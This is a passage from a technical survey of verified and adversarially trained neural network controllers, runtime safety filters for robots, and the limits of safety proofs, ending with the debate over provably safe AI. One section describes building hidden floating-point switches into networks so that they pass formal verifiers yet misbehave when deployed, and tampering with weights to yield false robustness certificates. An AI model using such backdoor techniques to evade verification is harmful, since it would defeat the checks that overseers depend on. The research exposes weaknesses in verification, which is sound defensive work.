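In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak include the disturbance in the proof. Their controller must hold a pendulum upright using a motor whose torque limit, 0.75 N·m, is barely enough to hold it horizontal. The disturbance can add as much as 0.075 N·m in either direction at every step. The controller is a small network with two memory values, so the closed loop has four state variables.

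Their certificate is a storage function, which generalises a Lyapunov function to systems with disturbances. At every step it must satisfy

V(next x) − V(x) ≤ γ² × disturbance² − error²

where the error is the pendulum's angle and turning rate. V can therefore rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance accounts for. Adding up the steps limits the total squared error to γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus a term for the starting state, much as in H-infinity control. The proof must also show that no permitted disturbance can push the state out of the certified region.

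The limit on the error is loose because γ is 100. Under a steady push of 0.075 N·m, it allows a root-mean-square error of 7.5, which is more than a full turn if the error is all in the angle. The guarantee that the pendulum stays in the region is probably more useful under strong disturbances.

Training starts from a controller and a quadratic storage function that conventional methods can supply. A neural network then reshapes the quadratic function, changing its value by at most half at any state. Each round of training has four parts:

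1. The program draws random states and disturbances from a box.
2. A gradient search looks for points where the conditions fail, because random samples can miss thin regions of failure. The program stores the worst points for reuse.
3. It updates the controller and storage function together to reduce the violations at the random and stored points.
4. A further penalty applies when any of 1,024 chosen states near the original region lies outside the current one, which encourages the region to grow.

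When the search has found no violations for a set number of rounds, the program simulates trajectories from a larger box and expands the training box to cover those that converge. Training ends when the box stops growing. α,β-CROWN then tests regions of different sizes to find the largest it can verify, and a quick gradient search rejects any size at which it finds a violation.

A second experiment removes the push and makes the motor unreliable. The actual torque can differ from the intended torque by up to 25%, and the error can change at every moment. The verifier treats this error as an additional input with a bounded range. The table gives the certified areas, in radians times radians per second, and the total time for training and proof.

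| Method | Area with pushes | Time | Area with motor error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The baseline uses linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. To use them, Junnarkar and colleagues had to replace the pendulum's sine term and the torque limit with cruder bounds, and this shrank the region they could certify.

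With pushes, the final area is 78 times the baseline, but most of the gain came from the verifier. α,β-CROWN certified an area of 8.2 for the original controller and storage function, which is 51 times the baseline. Training the storage function added 2.6, and training the controller as well added another 1.7. Adversarial training therefore enlarged the region by 52%, and the 78-fold increase is due more to the weakness of the baseline than to this training.

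After training, the gradient search found no violations over an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN proved there were none over an area of 12.5. Before training, both areas were 8.2. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to the trained storage function, which is more complicated and so harder to bound tightly. The remaining 0.6 is unproved but not known to be unsafe. The search may have missed a violation there, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose to confirm a condition that holds. Even a violation would show only that this storage function fails, because the pendulum might still behave well.

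### Larger systems and other properties

Other proofs cover larger systems but establish different things. Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and prove that it is contracting, meaning that nearby trajectories move closer together. Their certificate is a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance that can vary from state to state. They use the verifier's bound as the training loss, so a loss of zero proves contraction without separate verification. Training begins with a box 1% of the intended width and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero. The whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

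Distance under the metric shrinks at a continuous rate of at least 10% per second. The limits on the metric allow ordinary distance to grow up to sevenfold first, so the guarantee may not ensure that it is below its starting value until about 20 seconds have passed.

The guarantee applies only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the box. The box includes positions up to 10 m from the centre and speeds up to 5 m/s, so a quadrotor flying outwards at the edge will leave it whatever the controller does. Some simulated trajectories did leave, and the controller brought them back, but the proof doesn't cover that behaviour. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave for future work both a proof that trajectories stay inside and limits on the control inputs.

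In the two-stage method, proving stability can take much longer as the number of state variables grows. α,β-CROWN needed about 4 seconds or less for systems with two state variables, but 21 hours for the cart-pole, which has four. For a planar quadrotor with six, Li and colleagues spent 58 hours proving only that trajectories never leave a certain region. For two other systems with six variables, they relied on a gradient search that found no violations.

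For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 variables, longer searches often still found points where the certificate failed, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. The simulations are good evidence about typical starting states, but the failures show that the certificate cannot support a proof as it stands.

Sirman and colleagues avoid most of this work in their vancomycin study by reducing safety to a condition on one dose. Their network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and takes five inputs: drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They trained it by ordinary imitation learning on the doses that a simple rule gave 50 simulated patients every 12 hours for 24 days. They used no counterexamples, although they suggest building the safety condition into the training loss. The verifier checks all permitted values of the five inputs,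 but each check fixes the patient's absorption and elimination rates. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections.

| System | State variables | What the proof establishes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with pushes | 4, including controller memory | stays in the region, with limited error | 32 min, training and proof |
| Quadrotor, contraction | 10 | trajectories draw together while inside a box | 11 min, training and proof |
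| Cart-pole, two-stage | 4 | trajectories reach a small set around the target | 21 h, proof only |
| Planar quadrotor, two-stage | 6 | trajectories never leave a region | 58 h, proof only |
| Vancomycin dosing | 1, the concentration | never exceeds the limit, for any number of doses | not reported |

The times can't be used to rank the methods, because the properties and computers differ. Only the pendulum proof covers an outside disturbance that can change at every step. The quadrotor and cart-pole proofs allow for different starting states, but not for an adversary that pushes the system during the run.

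### What a proof needs that adversarial training does not

Adversarial training by trial and reward needs only a simulator and a score. This kind of proof also needs equations for the plant, written in operations the verifier can bound. If nobody knows the equations, the designer must first fit a model to data. The designer must also set explicit limits on the states and disturbances, and find a certificate as well as a controller. Success usually depends on starting with a reasonable controller and having few enough state variables for the verifier to cover.

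The final check is also essential. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a Lyapunov function against a learned adversary that alters properties such as mass, length and friction. They also search for counterexamples and add them to the training data. In their tests, the controller reached its target faster than controllers from four rival methods, both under random changes larger than those in training and against the trained adversary.

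Wei and colleagues promise "a theoretical guarantee of stability" in their abstract, but the Lyapunov theorem gives that guarantee only if its condition holds at every state. They acknowledge that their sampled loss cannot ensure this. They add a counterexample search to compensate, but don't follow it with a sound verifier. For their pendulum, a verifier would have to cover six dimensions, two for the state variables and four for the changing properties.

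## Filters that guard an unproved controller while it runs

A four-legged robot has about 36 state variables, far more than the proofs described so far can handle. Designers can instead leave the main controller unproved and add a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the robot takes it. If the action could lead to a failure, the filter substitutes one from a fallback controller designed only to keep the robot safe.

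*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a perfect filter as one that blocks an action only if it might take the robot out of the maximal safe set. This set contains every state from which some controller can still avoid failure under all permitted disturbances. Researchers can compute it systematically only for systems with no more than five or six state variables. Practical filters approximate it, so they may block safe actions, allow dangerous ones, or both.

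### One decision in the two-car example

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the gap must stay at 2 m or more. The fallback is full braking. The main controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed acceleration for one step of 0.05 s while the leader brakes fully.
2. It simulates the fallback from there, with the leader still braking, until both cars stop.
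3. It allows the acceleration if the simulated gap never falls below 2 m. Otherwise it brakes.
4. At the next step it repeats the check with new measurements.

If the gap is 4 m, the smallest simulated gap is 2.60 m, so the filter allows the acceleration. If the gap is 3.3 m, the smallest simulated gap is 1.90 m, so the filter brakes. Braking at once keeps the gap at 3.3 m even if the leader brakes fully.

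The filter allows an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. As long as the fallback works at the start, the follower always has a safe option, however bad the main controller is. But this is only true if the filter checks the fallback against the worst disturbance. When following a car, the worst disturbance is obviously the leader braking fully, but nobody knows which sequence of pushes is worst for a walking robot.

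### Training a fallback against a disturbance network

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train the fallback controller together with a network that chooses disturbances. The two networks play a reachability game, in which one side tries to reach a set of failure states and the other tries to stay out of it. The score of a run is its smallest safety margin g, which is negative in a failure state. V(x) is the best score that a controller can guarantee from state x, and it satisfies

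V(x) = max over u of [ min over d of the smaller of g(x) and V(next x) ]

The worst margin of a run is either the present one or a future one, so the equation takes the smaller of the two. The disturbance d comes after the control u, as robust safety requires. If V(x) is at least zero, some controller can keep the system safe forever.

A third network, the critic, learns to estimate this value. Hsu and colleagues update the critic and the disturbance network more often than the fallback. They also keep the most successful earlier versions of both players. They draw the fallback's opponent from the saved disturbance networks, favouring those that win most, so that the fallback doesn't adapt to a single opponent.

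### Bounding every permitted disturbance

None of these networks is reliable enough to guarantee safety. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned fallback only to suggest a plan, which a separate calculation then checks. One decision goes as follows:

1. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and the learned fallback for the next H steps, with no disturbance. This gives a reference path.
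2. It computes a linear correction that steers the car back towards the path whenever a disturbance pushes it off.
3. For each step, it computes a set containing every deviation from the path that the permitted disturbances could cause.
4. It places these sets around the path, adds the outline of the car, and checks that the result touches no obstacle. It also checks that the corrections stay within the limits of the controls.
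5. If the plan passes, the car takes the proposed action and the filter stores the plan. If not, the car follows the plan that last passed.

The correction in step 2 keeps the sets small. In the one-number plant, where the next x is 1.2x + u + w and w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the deviation without a correction can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and about 2.6 after ten. If the control also subtracts the current deviation, the deviation can reach at most 0.1 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.124 after three, and it never exceeds 0.125.

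Hsu and colleagues prove that once a plan passes, the filter keeps the system safe for at least H + 1 steps under any permitted disturbances. A badly trained fallback makes the filter reject more actions, but it does not invalidate a check that has passed. If the stored plan runs out before another one passes, the car uses the learned fallback with no safety guarantee. To guarantee safety indefinitely, every plan must also end in a set of states that a known controller can keep the system in forever.

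The theorem assumes correct equations, correct limits on the disturbances and a bound on the error from treating the car as linear near its path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this last error by enlarging the disturbance limits by 5%, so the theorem covers the experiment only if 5% was enough.

### A race car with a known optimum

They tested the method on a small simulated car on a straight road with five obstacles. The car has five state variables, few enough for a conventional program to calculate V on a grid of about 91 million points. They treated these values as the optimum.

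The learned critic stored less than a thousandth as many numbers as the grid. It wrongly labelled states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. Against the optimal disturbance, the learned fallback failed when started from 10.4% of the states where the optimal controller stays safe. Simulating the fallback against the learned disturbance wrongly predicted safety for 12% of the states where the fallback fails in the true worst case.

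To compare filters, Hsu and colleagues picked 395 starting states from which the main controller breaks a safety rule under the optimal disturbance. They ran the controller with each filter against that disturbance.

| Filter | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Sign of the learned critic | 94% |
| Simulation against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Bound on all disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

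They also chose only starts from which the learned fallback could survive, so the last row does not show that the filter works from every state. The critic also reached 100% when it had to predict a margin of at least 0.05. But that threshold has to be tuned by hand, which is difficult before a robot is in use, and the critic carries no guarantee.

Bounding every disturbance makes a filter intervene when it doesn't need to. Nguyen and colleagues report that the ISAACS filter overrode the main controller about five times as often as an optimal filter would.

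### Simulating one adversary instead

For legged robots, Nguyen and colleagues use a single simulation instead of sets. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the learned fallback, while the learned adversary attacks throughout. It accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling. One processor core can run this check for the full 36-variable model. The robots sent requests for about 3.5 checks a second, and the wireless link to the computer accounted for roughly 70% of the delay.

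The two kinds of filter make opposite mistakes. The ISAACS filter can reject a safe action because its sets are too large, but any action it accepts has been checked against every permitted disturbance. The filter that simulates a match can accept an unsafe action, because a robot that stays up in simulation shows only that this adversary failed to topple it. A simulated fall means that some permitted disturbance defeats the fallback, so the danger is real if the simulator is accurate.

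The two-car example shows how a weak adversary leads to a crash. Suppose the gap is 3.3 m and the learned adversary brakes at only 3 m/s². The filter predicts a smallest gap of 3.28 m and lets the follower accelerate. If the real leader brakes at 5 m/s², the gap will shrink to 1.90 m even if the follower brakes fully from the next step onwards, so the filter's next check comes too late.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this weakness by training new adversaries against each finished filter in simulation. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that had no fall. The critic filter uses the learned critic instead of a simulated match.

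| Disturbance | Gameplay filter | Critic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 86% |
| Adversary trained against the critic filter | 45% | 44% |
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

Random testing would have made both filters look good. The critic filter also did much worse against the other filter's adversary than against its own, so its own adversary was far from the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in a system where a failure would be unacceptable.

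The filter also requires a stable stance at the end of the match, because checking only for falls within the simulated time could miss a fall just after it. With this requirement, shortening the simulation makes the filter intervene more often. In one simulated test, the filter prevented every fall even when it simulated only ten steps ahead. Without the stance requirement, the robot fell more often at short horizons than it did under the main controller alone.

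### Two robots on a rope

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the filter on two real four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2. Training had covered only flat ground, with forces of up to 50 newtons. In the tests, either a person pulled the walking robot with a rope or the robot crossed uneven ground. The table shows how many of ten runs ended without a fall.

| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
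|---|---|---|---|
| S40, pulled | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| S40, uneven ground | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Go2, pulled | 8 | not tested | 0 |

With the gameplay filter, every fall involved a peak force above the training limit. The lowest peak force in a fall was 52.7 newtons on the S40 and 104.4 newtons on the Go2. These results are much better than the 3% in simulation, probably because a person with a rope is a far weaker opponent than an adversary trained against the filter.

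The unfiltered controller was a simple hand-made one, so it was easy to beat. The Go2's factory controller stayed up in seven runs, only one fewer than with the filter. But the strongest pull it survived was 135 newtons, compared with 215 with the filter. The forces varied from run to run, and Nguyen and colleagues caution against fine comparisons. The filter also slowed the S40, whose successful runs on uneven ground took 41 seconds on average with the filter and 16 without it.

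### Shields built from discrete models

When a system has few states, a program can solve the safety game exactly before the controller starts to learn. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call the resulting filter a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Building one requires a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model with finitely many states. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly marks any state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

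The shield has to plan ahead. Suppose a water tank must hold between 1 and 10 litres. An open valve adds 2 litres per step, users draw 0 or 1 litre per step, and once the valve opens it must stay open for three steps. Opening it can add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 4 litres. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow it to open at 8 litres, and the tank could overflow on the second step. At 1 litre, the shield forces the valve open.

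The shield from Alshiekh and colleagues can go before the learner, where it lists the safe actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe ones. The rule then holds during and after training, whatever the learning algorithm does. The guarantee assumes that the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do, so the shield for this tank is wrong if users sometimes draw 2 litres in a step.

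Most of the computation happens in advance, and it grows with the detail of the model. A coarser model needs less computation, but the resulting shield forbids more actions. If the model records only whether the tank holds 1 to 5 litres or 6 to 10, no shield exists, because in the lower range, opening the valve might cause an overflow and keeping it closed might empty the tank.

### Barrier layers inside the network

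A filter can also make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe, instead of switching to a fallback. At each step it solves an optimisation problem to find the action closest to the controller's proposal among those that satisfy a control barrier condition. For many vehicles and robots the action enters the equations of motion linearly (control-affine dynamics), so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

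Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* that a separate filter of this kind can be short-sighted, with unpredictable effects later in the run. In their experiments, two controllers with the safety constraint built in performed better than a controller with a separate filter.

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, make the quadratic program the last layer of the controller. A training program can differentiate its solution, so the earlier layers learn with the correction in place. The network also learns how cautious the barrier should be. In the two-car example, if the leader holds its speed, a simple version of the condition is

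follower's acceleration ≤ 2p × (leader's speed − follower's speed) + p² × (gap − 2)

where p is positive and sets how quickly the follower may approach the limit. Suppose the gap is 12 m, the leader drives at 15 m/s and the follower at 20 m/s. With p = 0.5, the follower must already brake at 2.5 m/s². With p = 1 it may hold its speed, and with p = 2 it may accelerate hard. BarrierNet lets p depend on what the network observes, which avoids much of the needless braking of a fixed cautious value.

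The guarantee assumes known control-affine dynamics, a start inside the safe set and a solution to the quadratic program at every step. The last assumption can fail when the actuators are weak. With p = 4, a follower that holds its speed until the condition first requires braking will eventually have to brake at 7.4 m/s². If it can manage only 5 m/s², the program will have no solution at that point. *From Space to Time* (2025) still describes it as a challenge to find a valid barrier function and keep such filters solvable. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that BarrierNet does not work when the action enters the dynamics nonlinearly.

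### Hardware results from 2026

A filter that only prevents failures may also prevent the robot from doing its job. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 robot jump across a 25 cm gap. They trained three filters by adversarial reinforcement learning and tested each in 1,000 simulated runs, in which an adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force.

| What the filter protects | No failure | Reached far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
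|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaching the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching it and staying safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first filter kept the robot fairly safe by stopping it from crossing. The third also worked on the real robot. Oh and colleagues prove that their filter preserves the ability to complete the task, but the proof requires exact values of the game. They say the guarantee does not automatically extend to learned values, which is consistent with the third filter's 13% failure rate in simulation.

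Switching to a fallback at the last moment is abrupt. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes newer filters that adjust the proposed action gradually as danger approaches. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), a filter on a Franka robot arm began correcting 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the arm came closest to an obstacle. A barrier filter based only on distance began correcting about 0.1 seconds before that point and produced jerkier motion. Neither filter allowed a collision, so the experiment shows smoother control but no difference in safety.

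Filters have also been used on larger robots. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a learned filter helped a humanoid with 29 joints recover from a light push while avoiding boxes, but the paper states that the method has no formal guarantee, and it gives no failure rates for the hardware. Detailed lookahead can still take a lot of computation. *Shield-Loco* (2026) simulates about 150 physics steps ahead for a Go2, and even with a powerful graphics card it updates its plan only three times a second.

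The limits on the disturbances matter on hardware too. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot had to avoid a small drone. In the training model, the drone kept a constant speed and heading, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random moments. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it when using a filter based on reachability, but avoided it when using the LEAP filter.

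## What a safety proof leaves out

The filter's model did not allow for the drone turning into the robot's path. Safety proofs also depend on a model. A proof covers every disturbance in the stated set, but only for the equations, sensor readings and safety rule it specifies, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic, which the deployed computer does not perform. If the real system differs from any of these assumptions, the controller can fail even though the proof is correct.

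### When the plant differs from the model

The scalar proof keeps x between −1 and 1 for a plant with a growth factor of 1.2. Suppose the real growth factor is 2.1. The same controller, u = −x, then gives

next x = 1.1x + w

From x = 1, a push of 0.1 takes the state to 1.2 in one step. Even from x = 0, a push of 0.1 at every step takes it out of the proved range on the eighth step.

A designer can guard against this by proving the property for a range of growth factors. For a factor g, the next x is (g − 1)x + w, which stays between −1 and 1 for any g from 0.1 to 1.9. But somebody has to measure the plant to know that g lies in that range. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN accepts a neural network as the model of the plant, and it can verify a loop whether that model is good or poor.

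The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues uses a very simple model of the patient. The model treats the body as one well-mixed volume, although they note that more accurate models exist. It assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals usually give vancomycin through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. It also fixes the rate at which each patient clears the drug, but kidney damage can change that rate during treatment.

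The earlier patient has 14 units in the blood, a limit of 20 and a dose that should add 6 at its peak. If the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and clears it at 0.1 per hour, it removes part of the dose before the rest arrives. If the kidneys stopped working just after the dose, the whole dose would build up and the total would reach about 21.7.

Many proofs also cover the state only at the controller's time steps. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) adds a margin for the difference between continuous motion and the stepped model, but drops it on empirical grounds when the steps are short enough. If two cars can each speed up or brake at 5 m/s² and the distance between them is checked every 0.05 s, that distance can fall at most 3 mm below the checked values between checks, so the margin hardly matters. With checks one second apart, it could fall 1.25 m below them.

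### Disturbances and obstacles outside the set

The barrier function for the two cars was based on the assumption that both brake at 5 m/s². With the follower at 20 m/s and the leader at 15 m/s, it classified a gap of 19.5 m as safe. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 m instead of 22.5 m. The follower still needs 40 m, so the cars collide.

The list of unsafe states can also go out of date when a new obstacle appears in a region that the certificate marks as safe. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, their program first tries to adjust the certificate alone. If that fails, it adjusts the controller too, and as a last resort it retrains both. It then checks that the old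 and repaired certificates agree wherever a trajectory can enter or leave the box, since otherwise a trajectory could become unsafe as it crosses the boundary.

On four benchmark systems with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and took 17.3 times as long on average when it succeeded. The repaired controllers received 16.2% less reward than the originals. A car at 20 m/s covers 400 m in 20 seconds, so the method suits machines that can stop and wait during the repair. It also needs the perception system to locate the obstacle.

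### A rule that misses the danger

A follower that stops dead on a motorway obeys the rule about keeping its distance from the leader, but the next car may hit it from behind. A verifier can't detect this kind of mistake because it checks only the rule it is given.

The vancomycin theorem contains a less obvious example. Sirman and colleagues intend it to hold for any patient who starts with a permitted concentration, but their printed formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given. The starting concentration affects the choice of the first dose but is not included in the total. For the patient who starts at 14 units, the formula gives a total of 6 at the peak of the first dose, when the true total is nearly 17.

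The theorem as printed therefore doesn't rule out an overdose in a patient who already has the drug in their blood. This looks easy to fix, because the condition that the verifier checks for each dose already counts all of the drug in the blood. The same argument should work once the theorem's total includes the starting amount. But a proof checker had accepted the theorem, and a person had to compare the formula with its purpose to find the omission.

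Some safety claims are made without a theorem to support them. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises adding a barrier condition to the training loss and treating the resulting controller as safe, because a penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not rule them out.

### Controllers that see through a camera

So far the controllers have mostly received exact measurements. If the scalar controller reads x + e instead of x, the next x is 0.2x − e + w, so the sensing error e acts as another disturbance. The proof still holds for any error up to 0.7. Such a limit is much harder to find with a camera, because nobody has an equation for the image a real camera will take from a given position in any light or weather.

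To verify a controller that relies on a camera, researchers replace the camera with a model that a verifier can analyse. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses the geometry of perspective to relate a landing aircraft's position to the image from its camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that generates images, for a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A second network uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and the controller steers at an angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. With the image generator in place of the camera, the closed loop consists entirely of networks and equations whose outputs a program can bound.

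*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this idea to emergency braking. A car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, estimating the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image. The paper divides the starting distances (0 to 60 m) and speeds (0 to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. The table compares its results with an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak. The generative adversarial network (GAN) varies its images with random noise. Because the world model instead uses physical quantities such as lighting, a reader can tell which conditions the proof covers.

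| Camera model | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the falsified cells do not show a fault in the controller, since no controller could avoid the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states. A car travelling at 30 m/s, for example, needs 57 m to stop at full braking of 7.9 m/s². The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells in the last row.

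The only complete result is for the less realistic camera model. The greyscale GAN's images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to simulated camera frames, where 1 means identical, and the colour world model's scored 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the benchmark's image-reading network to get the colour result. The replacement estimates distance with an average error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original, but they could verify 120 cells with it in about ten GPU-hours, compared with only 10 with the original. They state that no formal guarantee relates their camera model to the camera it replaces.

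### Arithmetic in the deployed computer

Most network verifiers prove properties of a network that computes in exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the precision and the order of additions can change the answer. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ in 32-bit.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built this sum into a neuron and used it as a hidden switch in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version was sensitive to the order of the additions. With the same software on a graphics processor, it was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

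None of the ten verifier set-ups then tested, including four from the CROWN family to which α,β-CROWN belongs, detected the precision switch or the hardest of three order switches. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a network.

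Rounding is much less of a problem when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. A certificate is meant to guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual distances. Counterexamples appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less.

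Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail before the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. In two other networks altered the same way, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false.

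These networks classify images, and the worst cases require an attacker who can set the weights. Rounding is unlikely to make a controller unsafe if it was trained without tampering and has a good margin. The scalar loop has a margin of 0.7, while 32-bit rounding changes a number near 1 by less than a ten-millionth. The risk is more serious for a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it can't trust.

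To account for rounding, Murray calculates a separate bound on how far it can move the network's outputs and requires enough margin to cover it. The check still takes milliseconds per image. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) explores hardware that would compute with real numbers directly, so that the proof and the device use the same arithmetic.

The verifier may also contain errors. Sirman and colleagues feed Marabou's result into Rocq as an assumption, without a certificate that Rocq can check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. They also found that translating their safety property for Marabou made the check unsound, so they had to rewrite the property in a stronger form.

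### What an adversary can check

An adversary can test the assumptions behind a proof by attacking a detailed simulator, or sometimes the machine itself. The scalar proof implies that a state starting at zero never goes beyond 0.125. If the real growth factor is 2.1, a steady push of 0.1 moves the state to 0.21 in two steps. The test therefore reveals the model's error six steps before the state leaves the safe range.

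Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer considered formal verification intractable for natural images, so they used adaptive stress testing on an image-based controller for a taxiing aircraft (*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020). The failures this method found involved more likely image disturbances than those found by simpler searches.

A search can also expose a bad rule. The overdose rule allows the vancomycin network to withhold the drug. An adversary that chose the patients and earned a reward for keeping them ill would soon reveal a network that did this, but someone would have to think of that reward first.

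Adversarial training and testing also depend on a simulator and a disturbance set. An adversary limited to braking at 5 m/s² will never find the crash that happens at 8 m/s², and a robot that falls in simulation may have fallen because the simulator models the contact between foot and floor badly. If a search and a proof give conflicting results for the same disturbances, their models probably differ, and measurements of the real system are needed to show which is right. Shi and colleagues tested the real system by replaying their attack on the physical ANYmal. But a physical robot can't survive thousands of falls, so most of the search still has to happen in simulation.

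### Whether high-stakes systems should need proof

People disagree about whether developers should have to prove the safety of high-stakes AI systems, including ones far more general than a cruise controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the model. They argue that testing is likely to be inadequate when people or other AI systems try to defeat the safety measures, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The defended Go programs support this argument, since they passed tests against old attacks but lost to new ones.

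In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tegmark argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter on that essay thinks the specification is just as hard to write. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers a fault in another computer on the internet would require a description of all those computers, including their undiscovered faults. In the talk *Formal Verification is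 Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology in some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be rough as long as it is sound. For example, a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 on a temperature can be correct even if it cannot predict the temperature. The scalar proof works the same way, since it covers every growth factor from 0.1 to 1.9. Ammann also proposes a run-time monitor that switches to a more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. She limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, and does not think the approach suits chatbots.

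Other supporters say the critics misunderstand their claims. Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 proposal seeks a measured limit on risk and does not require a failure rate of zero. Omohundro argues that engineers can design systems so that proof is possible. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on an approved list, so proving it safe would not require predicting which sequences are harmful. A safety board would still have to judge that when it wrote the list.

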